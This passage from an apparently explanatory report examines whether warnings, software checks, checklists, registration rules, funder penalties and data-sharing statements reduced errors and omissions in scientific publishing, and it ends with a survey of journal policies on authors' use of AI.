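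Researchers attach these gene lists to their papers as supplementary files, and other researchers reuse them. A 2004 article in *BMC Bioinformatics* described the problem and explained how to avoid it. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) checked whether the advice had worked. They wrote a program that looked for columns of gene names in the Excel files accompanying papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015, then searched those columns for dates and converted numbers. They checked every suspicious file by hand to confirm the result.

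Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained errors. The rate was 13.8% in *BMC Bioinformatics*, which had published the warning. Over the last five years of the study, the number of affected papers rose by about 15% a year, much faster than the number of papers published. In several files the errors were in the first few lines, so probably no reviewer had opened those files.

Readers could usually recover the original gene names, because most of the affected files listed another identifier beside each name. But 166 of the 987 affected files had no other identifier. For some genes, readers could not infer the original name from the date, because two different genes, *MARC1* and *MARCH1*, both turn into 1 March.

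The 2016 study got a lot of attention in the technology press and on social media, and some of its authors' colleagues hoped that this would reduce the errors. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, tested the idea on a much wider set of open-access genomics papers. They found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. The rate is higher than in the earlier study partly because the sample was different and partly because the new program also recognised the five-digit numbers. A fairer test of the warning is the rate in each year, measured in the same way throughout:

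| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.1% | 32.9% | 29.8% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 32.4% | 31.4% |

The warning had no visible effect on the error rate. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and the rate might have risen without the publicity, but there is no sign of that in the figures. The most likely explanation is that most people making the mistake never read about it, and that those who did still had to notice a few dates among thousands of rows.

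The alternative was for journals to check the files. Ziemann and colleagues had published their screening program and suggested that journals adapt it. They also described a check that takes about a minute, in which an editor copies the column of gene names into a new sheet and sorts it, moving any converted names to the top. Five years later, Abeysooriya and colleagues wrote that editors still had no systems in place to catch the errors before publication.

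In 2020 the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves the official names of human genes, changed some of those names. The committee's staff explain in *Genenames.org* that it had become clear that telling people to change their Excel settings would not solve the problem. According to *The importance of being the HGNC*, the committee renamed 27 genes, so that *MARCH1* became *MARCHF1* and *SEPT1* became *SEPTIN1*, for example. It first agreed the new names with the researchers who worked on those genes.

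Renaming prevents these errors for anyone who uses the new names, but old names survive in older data and software. The developers of *Gene Updater*, a web tool that repairs converted names, looked at files published in 11 journals in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 of the 81 that contained gene names (34.6%). The sample is small, and it counts files while the 2021 study counted papers, so it cannot show whether the error rate had changed. But the errors were still occurring two years after the renaming. The committee's changes also covered only some of the vulnerable names. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names across animals, plants, fungi and protists that Excel converted. They also found a paper in which *TAMM41* had turned into Jan-41, apparently because the Finnish for January is *tammikuu*.

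The last change came from Microsoft, which in October 2023 made an Excel setting broadly available that lets users turn off the conversion to dates, along with three other automatic conversions. Fifadra writes in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that users can also have Excel warn them when they open a text file it is about to convert. The setting does not work while a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, is running. Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* cautions that Excel may still treat entries with a space or hyphen, such as JAN-1, as dates.

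The bigger limitation is that Microsoft, unlike the S-PLUS vendor, did not change the default, so the conversion still happens unless users switch it off. Office Watch's *Avoid Date and Number Mistakes with better data conversion in Excel 365/2024* calls this understandable because other users are used to the conversion, but notes that the risk remains. Geneticists have to know about the problem to switch the conversion off, and those who know about it could already avoid it by formatting the column as text. For everyone else, Microsoft's fix is about as effective as a warning.

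### False positives in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, usually while a person performs a task. Analysis software divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and tests each one for a response. If the task had no effect, about 1,000 of 100,000 voxels would still pass a threshold of p = 0.01 by chance.

Many researchers deal with this by looking for clusters. They keep the voxels that pass the first threshold, then report only clusters so large that chance alone would produce one in just 5% of studies. That size is hard to work out because signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. Noise therefore also forms clusters, and the right size limit depends on how far the similarity extends.

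In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested the three most common packages for analysing brain scans, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took scans of people who were resting and analysed them as if those people had been performing a task, so any cluster of task-related activity the software reported was false. They ran about three million of these analyses, with different random groups and settings. The software should have reported a cluster in 5% of analyses, but in the worst case it reported one in 70%.

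In *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) re-examined the published results and found that the worst case was not typical. Most methods gave false positives in 15% to 40% of analyses with a first threshold of p = 0.01, and in 5% to 15% with the stricter p = 0.001. Cox and colleagues maintain AFNI, so they had an interest in playing the problem down, but they used the critics' own data and accepted that the rates were too high.

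The main cause was an assumption about noise that all three packages shared. They took the correlation between two voxels a distance *r* apart to follow a bell curve, exp(−*r*²/2*b*²), which falls almost to zero within a short distance. In real brains it falls quickly at first and then levels off into a long tail. Cox and colleagues found that a mixture of two curves fits much better:

*a* · exp(−*r*²/2*b*²) + (1 − *a*) · exp(−*r*/*c*)

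As an illustration, if *b* = 3 mm, *c* = 10 mm and *a* = 0.6, the correlation at a distance of 12 mm is 0.0003 with the bell curve and 0.12 with the mixture. Noise with the longer tail forms bigger clumps, so too many of them exceed a size limit based on the bell curve.

AFNI also had its own bug, which was about 15 years old. The program found the size limit by generating and smoothing artificial noise, but it handled the edges of the volume wrongly and set the limit slightly too low. This bug mattered much less than the shared assumption, although some news reports blamed it for invalidating 15 years of research. Cox and colleagues compared the versions before and after the repair and found that the bug had added at most three to five percentage points to the false-positive rate at the looser threshold and one or two at the stricter one. They had fixed it in May 2015 and listed the change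 as minor in the program's public log.

*Cluster failure* caused much of the alarm by claiming that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the number of fMRI papers ever published. Thomas Nichols, one of its authors, said he regretted the number and calculated a better estimate in NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data. Of those, 59% corrected for testing many voxels. Of the papers with a correction, 79% used clusters, and 24% of those used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. Multiplying these figures gives about 3,600 papers, which Nichols rounded to 3,500. The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying the error was one of interpretation rather than fact, but then agreed.

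Even those 3,500 papers are not all wrong, because a strong effect would still appear in a proper analysis, though a weak one might be noise. Nichols was more surprised that, by the same calculation, about 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests.

The threshold a researcher used seems to have depended heavily on the software package. Among the 480 studies counted in Nichols's post, 53 of the 68 that used FSL had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 that used SPM. Most researchers probably kept whatever threshold their software or colleagues suggested, though the difference may instead have arisen because careful researchers preferred SPM.

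Other researchers followed a rule of thumb and ignored clusters smaller than 10 voxels. Cox and colleagues trace one version of the rule to a 2009 paper that had tested it on a single group of 32 people, with fairly large voxels. *Cluster failure* tested the rule with much smaller voxels, 10 of which filled the space of 1.3 of the originals, and found a false-positive rate well over 50%.

Experts had apparently known about part of the problem for years. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply to the 2016 results, argues that cluster tests fail only when the first threshold is loose and describes this failure as well known. If so, statisticians' knowledge had done little to help the researchers who wrote several thousand papers.

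The AFNI team then replaced the bell curve with the mixture, which greatly lowered the false-positive rate. With the stricter threshold, the rate was close to 5% for some experimental designs but still somewhat high for those with long blocks of task and rest. The team also added a method that makes fewer assumptions. It randomly flips the signs of participants' leftover noise, repeats the test 10,000 times, and measures how large a cluster turns up by chance. In the team's simulations, this kept false positives close to 5% at every threshold of 0.01 or stricter. These results show that the repaired tool works, but not how many researchers use it or what happened to the error rate in published papers.

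### Recomputing p-values with statcheck

In psychology, a large share of the known errors arise after the software has run the analysis. An author types the wrong digit, copies a number from the wrong row or forgets to update the text after rerunning an analysis. Psychologists report most tests in a standard format, so readers can detect many of these slips without the data.

A paper that compares two groups of 15 people might report "t(28) = 1.90, p = .04". The 28 is the degrees of freedom, here the number of people minus two. The 1.90 is the test statistic, which measures the difference between the groups relative to the noise. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Anyone can recalculate it from the other two numbers.

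Statcheck, a free program that Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp developed, finds results like this in the text of a paper and recalculates each p-value. Here it gets .068. It also allows for rounding. The true statistic could have been anything from 1.895 to 1.905, which gives p-values between about .067 and .069. What happens next depends on what the author wrote:

| Reported p-value | Matches .067 to .069? | Same side of .05? | Result |
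|---|---|---|---|
| .07 | Yes, after rounding | Yes | Consistent |
| .06 | No | Yes | Inconsistent |
| .04 | No | No | Inconsistent, and the conclusion may change |

By convention, psychologists call a result significant if p is below .05. The author who wrote .04 has therefore either claimed an effect that the test does not support or mistyped the statistic, and Statcheck cannot distinguish between these. It can also raise false alarms. If the author had a good reason to test for a difference in only one direction, the correct p-value would be half as large, .034. Statcheck searches for phrases such as "one-tailed" to allow for this, but authors don't always include them. Statcheck also misses results that are in tables or in a non-standard format.

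In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (2016), Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues used the program to extract more than 250,000 p-values from eight major psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. About half of the papers with readable tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and about one in eight contained one that might have changed the conclusion. Serious errors were more common among results reported as significant, perhaps because researchers check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. The average rate of errors was stable or falling over the period, so a recent decline in standards did not cause the problem.

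Two journals then began using the program in peer review, *Psychological Science* in 2016 and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2017. In *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline in Statistical-Reporting Inconsistencies*, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) matched each journal with a similar one that had not adopted statcheck, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They compared more than 7,000 papers, with over 147,000 test results, published in the four journals before and after the change. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits the scope for choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards.

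Errors fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck than in the others, both for inconsistent p-values in general and for the serious inconsistencies that change whether a result is significant at the .05 level. Because there were comparison journals, this is better evidence than any available on image screening.

However, the journals had not adopted statcheck at random. *Psychological Science* was among the first to adopt several reforms, including badges for papers that shared their data, and some of these could also have made authors more careful. Nuijten also helped develop the program, though the advance registration and simple outcome leave less room for bias than usual.

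Another limitation is that the researchers used statcheck to measure its own effect. An author who gets a warning can go back to the data and correct whatever is wrong. A lazier author could change the p-value to fit a mistyped statistic, or move the result to a table, where the program will not find it. Any of these would lower the measured error rate. The first seems the most likely in most cases, since correcting a typing error takes an honest author little effort, but statcheck only compares printed numbers with each other, so it cannot show that they match the data.

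The study also cannot separate filtering (journals catching errors during review) from deterrence (authors running the free program before submitting), because it covers only published papers. Either way, checking takes much less work here than examining images by eye, because statcheck does the recalculation automatically and staff or authors need to look only at what it flags.

### The journal that banned p-values

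*Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values in February 2015. Its editors, David Trafimow and Michael Marks, objected less to careless reporting than to the logic of significance testing, which they considered invalid. They also thought that p < .05 was too easy a bar to clear and sometimes served as an excuse for weak research. Authors could still submit papers containing p-values, but had to remove them before publication, along with test statistics and any statements about whether a difference was significant. The journal also banned confidence intervals, which show the range of effects compatible with the data. The editors asked instead for fuller descriptive statistics and encouraged larger samples.

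A ban on p-values is easy to enforce, since an editor can see whether a manuscript contains one, but it was harder to predict what authors would do without them. Fricker, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology After Their p-Value Ban*, read all 31 papers that the journal published in 2016, the first full year of the ban. They found several cases in which authors drew stronger conclusions than the data would have supported if they had considered statistical significance. Readers would mostly have been unable to tell, because the papers did not readily provide the necessary information.

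Suppose two groups of 20 people rate their mood after an experiment, and the averages are 5.2 and 4.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each group. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time if the treatment did nothing, but an author who didn't run a test might write that the treatment improved mood. Readers can calculate that percentage themselves only if the paper reports the averages, standard deviations and group sizes.

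Fricker and colleagues did not assess papers from before the ban in the same way, and authors in social psychology already overstated results when they could report p-values. So the study can't show that the ban made things worse. But it gives little reason to think that removing a misused number made authors more cautious. The editors also may not have considered that the ban would stop Statcheck from finding errors in the journal's papers, because the program compares test statistics with p-values.

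## Checklists, trial registration and withheld grant payments

Many papers leave out far more than the numbers behind a p-value. Journals and funders have tried to get researchers to report their work more fully, or to make it public at all, using methods from polite emails to delayed grant payments. In a few cases they asked for nearly the same thing with different amounts of pressure, which gives us some idea of how much difference the extra pressure made.

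### Two checklists for animal experiments

Suppose a researcher gives a drug to ten mice and compares them with ten others. She may pick the liveliest ten for the drug unless she assigns the mice at random. She may also score the treated mice's recovery generously if she knows which ones they are. She can avoid this by having a colleague score all the mice blind, without knowing which group each was in. Readers also need to know why she used ten mice per group and whether she left any out of the analysis. Papers often omit this information, and those that do tend to report larger effects.

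The ARRIVE guidelines, published by an expert group in 2010, list what a paper on animal research should report. Many journals endorsed them, but reporting hardly improved. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking each author directly would help. Between March and June 2015, the journal *PLOS ONE* randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research into two groups. It handled one group as usual. In the other, it emailed authors to ask them to complete a checklist, giving the page on which they had dealt with each item. If no checklist came back, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript proceed. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts, and neither the authors nor the reviewers knew about the experiment.

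The journal accepted 672 of these papers. Trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper came from, scored each one against the 38 parts of the guidelines. No paper complied in full. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant parts without the checklist and 39.5% with it. Compliance clearly improved for only one part, which covers how the animals were kept (lighting, food, water and so on). The share of papers that met it was 52% without the checklist and 74% with it. This may be because authors can add such details in a few minutes without admitting any weakness in the experiment. The trial could have missed small improvements in other parts, because testing 38 parts at once requires a strict standard of evidence for each.

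The *Nature* journals had introduced their own checklist in May 2013. Authors had to complete it when they revised a manuscript, and editors were closely involved. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (Macleod and colleagues, 2019) compared 443 papers from these journals, about half of them submitted before the change, with 436 papers on similar subjects from other publishers. The main measure was whether a paper on animals covered all four of the points above: random assignment, blinding, sample size and exclusions. In the *Nature* journals, none of 203 papers did so before the change and 31 of 189 (16.4%) did afterwards. In the other journals, one paper did so in each period.

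Hair and colleagues looked at the same four points, which allows a rough comparison:

| Share of papers reporting | *PLOS ONE*, no checklist | *PLOS ONE*, checklist | *Nature* journals, before | *Nature* journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether animals were assigned at random | 29% | 42% | 10% | 68% |
| Blinding | 19% | 19% | 4% | 23% |
| Animals left out of the analysis | 13% | 14% | 14% | 31% |
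| A sample-size calculation | 4% | 8% | 2% | 15% |

The two teams scored papers by somewhat different criteria, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but the changes should be. The *Nature* journals improved more on every point.

### Why one checklist worked better

Most authors at *PLOS ONE* filled in the checklist but changed their manuscripts little. Only 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group lacked a completed checklist, and excluding them made little difference to the results. Macleod and colleagues cite a similar finding about a checklist for clinical trials, where the submitted form matched the published paper in only one of six studies. Unless someone compares the form with the manuscript, a completed checklist shows only which boxes the authors ticked.

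An editor at the *Nature* journals might notice if an author didn't follow the checklist. The timing probably helped too, because an author whom *Nature* has invited to revise a paper has a strong reason to satisfy the editor, whereas an author who has just submitted to *PLOS ONE* doesn't yet know whether the journal wants the paper. The *Nature* checklist was also shorter, with about ten items.

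Some of the difference may come from how the studies were done. The *PLOS ONE* study was a randomised trial, while the *Nature* study compared papers before and after a change. Editors and reviewers may have started paying more attention to these issues in other ways at the same time. The comparison papers came from 198 journals, few of which resembled *Nature*. Two other studies partly address this objection. Han and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, compared against *Cell*, a much closer rival, and also found better reporting with the checklist. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* scored papers by computer and found that *Nature*'s average rose by nearly two points over a few years, while the average for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published several reports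 calling for more rigour, rose from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

Hair and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial at a medical journal, in which checking manuscripts against reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final papers.

Still, better reporting does not necessarily mean better experiments. After the change, 63% of the *Nature* papers mentioned blinding, but only 23% said the researchers had used it. Most of the others that mentioned it complied by stating that the researchers had not. This is useful to readers, who would otherwise have to guess. But many of these researchers had probably finished most of their experiments before they saw the checklist, so the study provides little evidence about whether the checklist changed how people work with animals.

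Even at the *Nature* journals, compliance was far below the study's 80% target. That target was very demanding because a paper had to cover all four points. If compliance with each point were independent of the others, each would have to reach about 95%. Checking is also slow. Macleod and colleagues, with 35 trained assessors, took 17 months to score fewer than 900 papers, while *PLOS ONE* was receiving about 44,000 submissions a year.

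### No registration, no publication

A different problem is that some clinical trials are never published. If a company runs five trials of a drug and publishes the two that went well, doctors will think too highly of the drug. A public register, in which researchers describe each trial before it starts, at least shows that the other three exist.

US law already required sponsors to register some trials, but many did not. *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, a US government article, reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked the trials that should have been registered between May and July 2004. NIH had registered 95% of those it funded, and drug companies had registered 66% of theirs.

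That September the medical editors of the ICMJE announced that their journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Any trial that began enrolling patients on or after 1 July 2005 had to be in a public register first, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. *The ICMJE and URM* notes that only the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov met the committee's conditions at the time.

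Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) measured the response in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*. Registrations rose by 73% in under five months and the number of organisations supplying them nearly tripled, as Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality*. Registrations rose most sharply among universities, whose staff depend heavily on publication. The register had only recently begun accepting foreign trials, which may have contributed, but the timing points strongly to the editors' deadline. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found a similar peak in a Japanese register around September 2005. Registrations in Japan then fell below 40 a month for about two and a half years, presumably in part because researchers had already registered the backlog of trials under way.

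The editors' deadline made people register trials, but it could not by itself ensure that the entries were informative. Zarin and colleagues found that the main outcome field was blank for 24% of the 2,670 trials that companies added between May and October. This field is one of the most important because, without it, a company can measure ten things and later present the most flattering one as what it had planned to test.

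New trial registrations worldwide kept rising, from 3,294 in 2004 to 23,384 in 2013, a fivefold increase relative to the number of published trials (Viergever 2015). Other funders and governments also introduced requirements during those years, so the growth cannot all be credited to the editors.

How closely a journal applied the rule seems to have mattered a great deal. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* looked at randomised trials published in leading clinical journals in November 2010:

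| Journal | Trials giving a registration number |
|---|---|
| ICMJE members | 38 of 39 (97%) |
| Other journals that said they followed ICMJE rules | 95 of 190 (50%) |
| Journals that did not | 33 of 73 (45%) |

Journals that merely said they followed the rules did little better than those that made no such claim. Some authors had registered their trials but left out the registration number, though the researchers found only 14 such cases among the 229 trials in the first two rows. The members are also among the most prestigious medical journals, and may attract larger and better-organised trials. Even so, a gap of 47 percentage points is hard to explain without enforcement. Enforcing this rule takes almost no effort, because an editor only has to look for a registration number and reject the paper if it is missing.

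Trials had to be registered before the first patient enrolled, so an author could not fix a missing registration after an editor complained, as they could a poor figure or a wrong p-value. Where trials were properly registered, someone had therefore changed what they did before the trial began, probably in many cases because they expected a journal to refuse the paper otherwise. This is better evidence of deterrence than any of the image-screening studies provide.

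Journals' requirement that trials be registered only partly worked, because authors could publish in less strict journals. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled 19 studies and estimated that the share of published randomised trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

### The law on reporting results

Registration makes a trial's existence public but not its results, so a 2007 US law required many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within 12 months of collecting the final data on the main outcome. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the FDA could not enforce this until 2016, when a new rule allowed it to issue fines.

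This penalty is nominally much heavier than a rejected manuscript, but *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* describes how many sponsors went on ignoring the requirement and federal officials did little to enforce it. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, though a wider duty makes little difference to a sponsor who does not expect a fine. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the usual compliance tracker did not yet count these older trials.

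*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined both requirements in the same 1,091 trials, which finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance, posted summary results for 46% and published journal articles on 69%. The law did not cover every trial in the group, and writing up results takes more work than registering. The incentives also differ. A researcher has to register a trial to publish it in a major journal, but gains almost nothing from posting the results in the register once the article is out.

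The law may still have had some effect without fines. About 90% of the trials in the British study had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov by October 2020, long after they were due by international standards, and the tracker counted only four of the unreported trials as covered by the US law. The comparison with California is rough, since British researchers may have reported their results elsewhere. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, an article on a new World Health Organization statement that all trials should report, Goldacre (2015) argued for audits and for holding individuals accountable.

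### NIH's public access policy

NIH asked three times, with more force each time, for the papers it had funded to be free to read in PubMed Central, an online archive run by the US National Library of Medicine. It is rare for one body to strengthen the same request in this way.

**In the first stage, from May 2005, deposit was voluntary.** NIH asked researchers to deposit each paper within 12 months. *Open access*, written from the viewpoint of a commercial publisher, reports that authors deposited 1,636 of about 43,000 eligible papers in the first eight months, or just under 4%. *Instituting Change* (Parthasarathy, 2006) reports that the rate was still 4% after a year.

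In a publishers' survey, 85% of NIH-funded authors had heard of the request to deposit their papers, though only 18% said they knew a lot about it. Many were confused about which version of a paper their publishing agreement allowed them to upload, and 20% said they intended to deposit their papers but had not got around to it. This last group did not object to the request but had no effective deadline.

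**In the second stage, from 2008, deposit was compulsory.** *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* found 72.4% of its sample of NIH-funded articles from 2009 in the archive, although some had arrived late. The earlier figure of 4% is a little misleading as a starting point because it leaves out about 5,400 articles that journals had deposited automatically. If all of those were NIH-funded and came from the same period, the starting figure would be about 15%. Even a rise from 15% to 72% is far larger than anything the *PLOS ONE* checklist achieved.

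The researchers had not yet lost any money. But the request was now a condition of their grants, and NIH could see who had ignored it. Publishers and universities also had more reason to make depositing easy. There was no comparison group, and free access was becoming more common anyway, but that trend is unlikely to explain most of so large a change in about four years.

**In the third stage, from 2013, NIH delayed payments.** A researcher with a multi-year grant could have to wait for the next instalment until the papers from that grant complied. This penalty is much milder than those NIH now threatens for AI-written applications. It is also easier to use, because NIH only has to check whether a paper is in the archive, not prove what anyone intended, and the researcher can end the delay by depositing the paper. The university has to wait for the money too, so its administrators have a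 reason to chase the author.

It is difficult to say how much the delays increased compliance. Most authors were already complying, so only about a quarter of papers could still be brought into compliance. *Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research* cites a study that placed NIH among the funders with the highest compliance, and recommends that Canada's main health research funder copy two of its methods: withholding money and keeping a database that links grants to papers. The share of the Canadian funder's papers that were free to read was lower in 2017 than in 2014, though the decline disappeared when the researchers compared two-year periods. Even if the decline was real, it would not show what happens without a financial penalty, because Canada had also stopped requiring immediate deposit.

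By then some researchers took the policy for granted. *Publishing habits and perceptions of open access publishing and public access* describes interviews with nine research fellows who had published NIH-funded papers. All of them supported the policy, and several said it had been in place throughout their careers and was "second nature". Nine people is a tiny sample, but such a habit could keep compliance high even if NIH rarely delayed a payment.

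### Data available on request

Many journals now require authors to state whether others can see their data, a rule that is easy to impose and that authors soon follow. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) examined 47,593 papers published after *PLOS ONE* introduced this requirement in 2014. Papers without a statement became much rarer, but only about 20% of the statements said the data were in a public repository, the journal's preferred way to share data.

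Many authors offer instead to supply the data on request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested these offers in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022). They checked every article that 333 open-access BioMed Central journals published in January 2019 and found 1,792 whose authors had said they would share their data. When they emailed those authors to ask for it, 122 (6.8%) supplied it.

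Mirko Gabelica's doctoral thesis, *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (2021), reports that the emails went out in early 2021, about two years after the papers were published, with one reminder to anyone who had not replied. In all, 1,461 authors never answered and another 77 messages bounced. Some of those who refused had good reasons, such as consent forms that did not allow sharing. Others had left the institution and lost access to the data, and one had misplaced it. One author wrote back, "What advantage will I get from sharing?" Ten stopped replying after Gabelica had signed the confidentiality or data transfer agreement they had asked for.

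The test was perhaps a little unfair. Gabelica wanted to know whether authors would share their data but had no plans to use it, and one author declined to prepare files for a study that had no use for them. Someone with a specific scientific question might do better. Michèle Nuijten, who helped develop statcheck, had such a question about a 2023 trial of mindfulness therapy. The authors had promised to put the data in a university repository when the paper was accepted, and to give others access "for any purpose" a year after publication. In *Promised Data Unavailable?*, Nuijten describes nine months of unanswered emails. The journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*, told her that it encouraged sharing but could not make the authors approve her request. Nuijten argues that it could, for example, have corrected the false statement, or at least sent the authors a stern email.

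Authors who offer to share their data may be no more willing to do so than others. In an earlier study for the same thesis, Gabelica requested data from 619 anaesthesiology trials and received it for one of the 24 papers with a data-sharing statement (4%) and 23 of the other 595 (also 4%). With only 24 papers in the first group, the similarity could easily be chance, but a study of surgical trials found a similar pattern. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 trials from before the ICMJE began requiring data-sharing statements with 65 from afterwards. The number with a statement rose from none to 11, but the team could obtain data for only two trials in each group, and none of the five authors who had offered to share on request answered.

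These authors risked almost nothing. A journal normally learns that a promise to share data was false only if a reader asks for the data, is ignored and complains. Nuijten's experience suggests that the journal may do nothing even then. Statements about AI use are just as easy to demand and even harder to verify, because readers have nothing they can request to check them.

Martin-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Gonzalo and Moher (2026) argue in *PLOS Medicine* that compliance with data-sharing policies remains low and enforcement weak. Moher told *Times Higher Education* ("Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told", 2026) that journals should stop accepting offers to share data on request and should confirm that the data are accessible before accepting a paper. *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* recently made sharing data and code mandatory. *Psychological Science* goes further by having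 a team of editors, including Nuijten, check the numbers reported in a manuscript before publication.

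## Journal rules on authors' use of AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January some researchers had listed it as an author of their papers. Editors quickly objected. *Science* was one of the strictest and banned AI-written text. It relaxed the ban in November 2023, according to a fact sheet from Balospe, and now accepts AI help with writing if authors declare it in the cover letter and in the paper, including the exact prompt and tool version.

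Many publishers were slower to make rules, but those that had them mostly agreed on the main points. Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues, in *Policies on Artificial Intelligence Among Academic Publishers*, checked 163 publishers in the last four months of 2023 and found that 56 had a public policy on authors' use of generative AI. None of the 56 accepted an AI tool as an author, 49 required authors to disclose their use of AI, and only four banned its use entirely. A later audit of 100 journals, *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, found that 97 ruled out AI authors, 96 required disclosure and 93 allowed AI-assisted writing. They disagreed mainly about AI-generated images, which 37 allowed and 39 did not.

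Editors refuse to list AI tools as authors because an author has to answer for the work. If a reader finds a mistake, the author must explain and correct it, and may lose a job over it. A chatbot cannot reliably explain or correct mistakes, and it cannot be penalized for them.

### What journals require now

In January 2026, the ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations, covering disclosure and authorship. Authors should tell the journal at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. The cover letter and, where appropriate, the paper should describe how they used it. Authors should also name the tool and say what they used it for, according to ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

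The most important addition is the warning in ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* that nondisclosure may require corrective action and "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", though the document does not specify which. The US federal definition of misconduct is narrower and does not cover merely hiding the use of a chatbot. A journal could therefore decide that an author committed misconduct and report her to her university, which might find that it had no case under the federal rules.

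The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and 12 other medical journals, issued a much more detailed policy in August 2026. It includes a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses and gives reasons for the prohibitions, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), whose author disclosed using AI to research and organise it, goes through the list:

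| JAMA Network's rule | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Allowed without disclosure | Checking grammar and spelling |
| Allowed with disclosure | Preparing a research manuscript, searching the literature, translating, doing research, plotting results |
| Prohibited | Drafting opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments; generating or formatting references; creating or altering clinical images, except as part of a disclosed research method; replying to reviewers or editors |

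The prohibitions respond to an increase editors had already noticed in manuscripts with plausible but nonexistent references, and to a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people with no expertise in the subject. An author who has to disclose AI use must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where she used it. She must also confirm that the authors take responsibility for the result.

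PLOS, the non-profit publisher of *PLOS ONE* and *PLOS Medicine*, also revised its policy in 2026. According to PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics*, the revision brought together the rules for authors, editors and reviewers and clarified what authors must disclose. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2 December 2026) explained the changes to the journal's authors and readers.

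The new PLOS rules seem to require less disclosure than the old ones. In April, PLOS still required authors to disclose any contribution by an AI tool to a study or an article's contents, according to Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*. Now they don't need to mention help with spelling, grammar or rephrasing for clarity. They must still disclose AI use that generates or revises content or supports the research, according to *PLOS Medicine AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks. For each tool, they must describe what it affected and how they checked its output.

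In June 2026, the American Physical Society also widened the uses of AI it permits, as Knowledgespeak reported. Before that, it allowed AI only for polishing, condensing and light editing.

By contrast, several Chinese journals banned even AI polishing in October 2026. Zhong (钟, 2026) quotes their announcements in *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* ("Several journals refuse AI involvement in writing manuscripts, even polishing"). *Wutaishan Yanjiu*, a journal about the Buddhist mountain Wutai, will return any manuscript that an author used AI to generate, rewrite, polish or translate, and may refuse that author's later submissions. Its editors had received manuscripts with empty prose, altered quotations, fictitious references and invented historical facts. The three editions of the *Journal of Shenyang Normal University* announced a similar ban and called it temporary.

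*Qingnian Xuebao*, a journal of youth studies, gave a more philosophical reason. Its editors consider an idea inseparable from the words that express it, so a text that AI has polished no longer fully shows the author's own thinking. They invited "hand-rubbed" manuscripts, using a slang term for handmade. But they admitted that they could not reliably detect AI use in submissions, or even in articles they had already published, and said that authors would be responsible for any problems.

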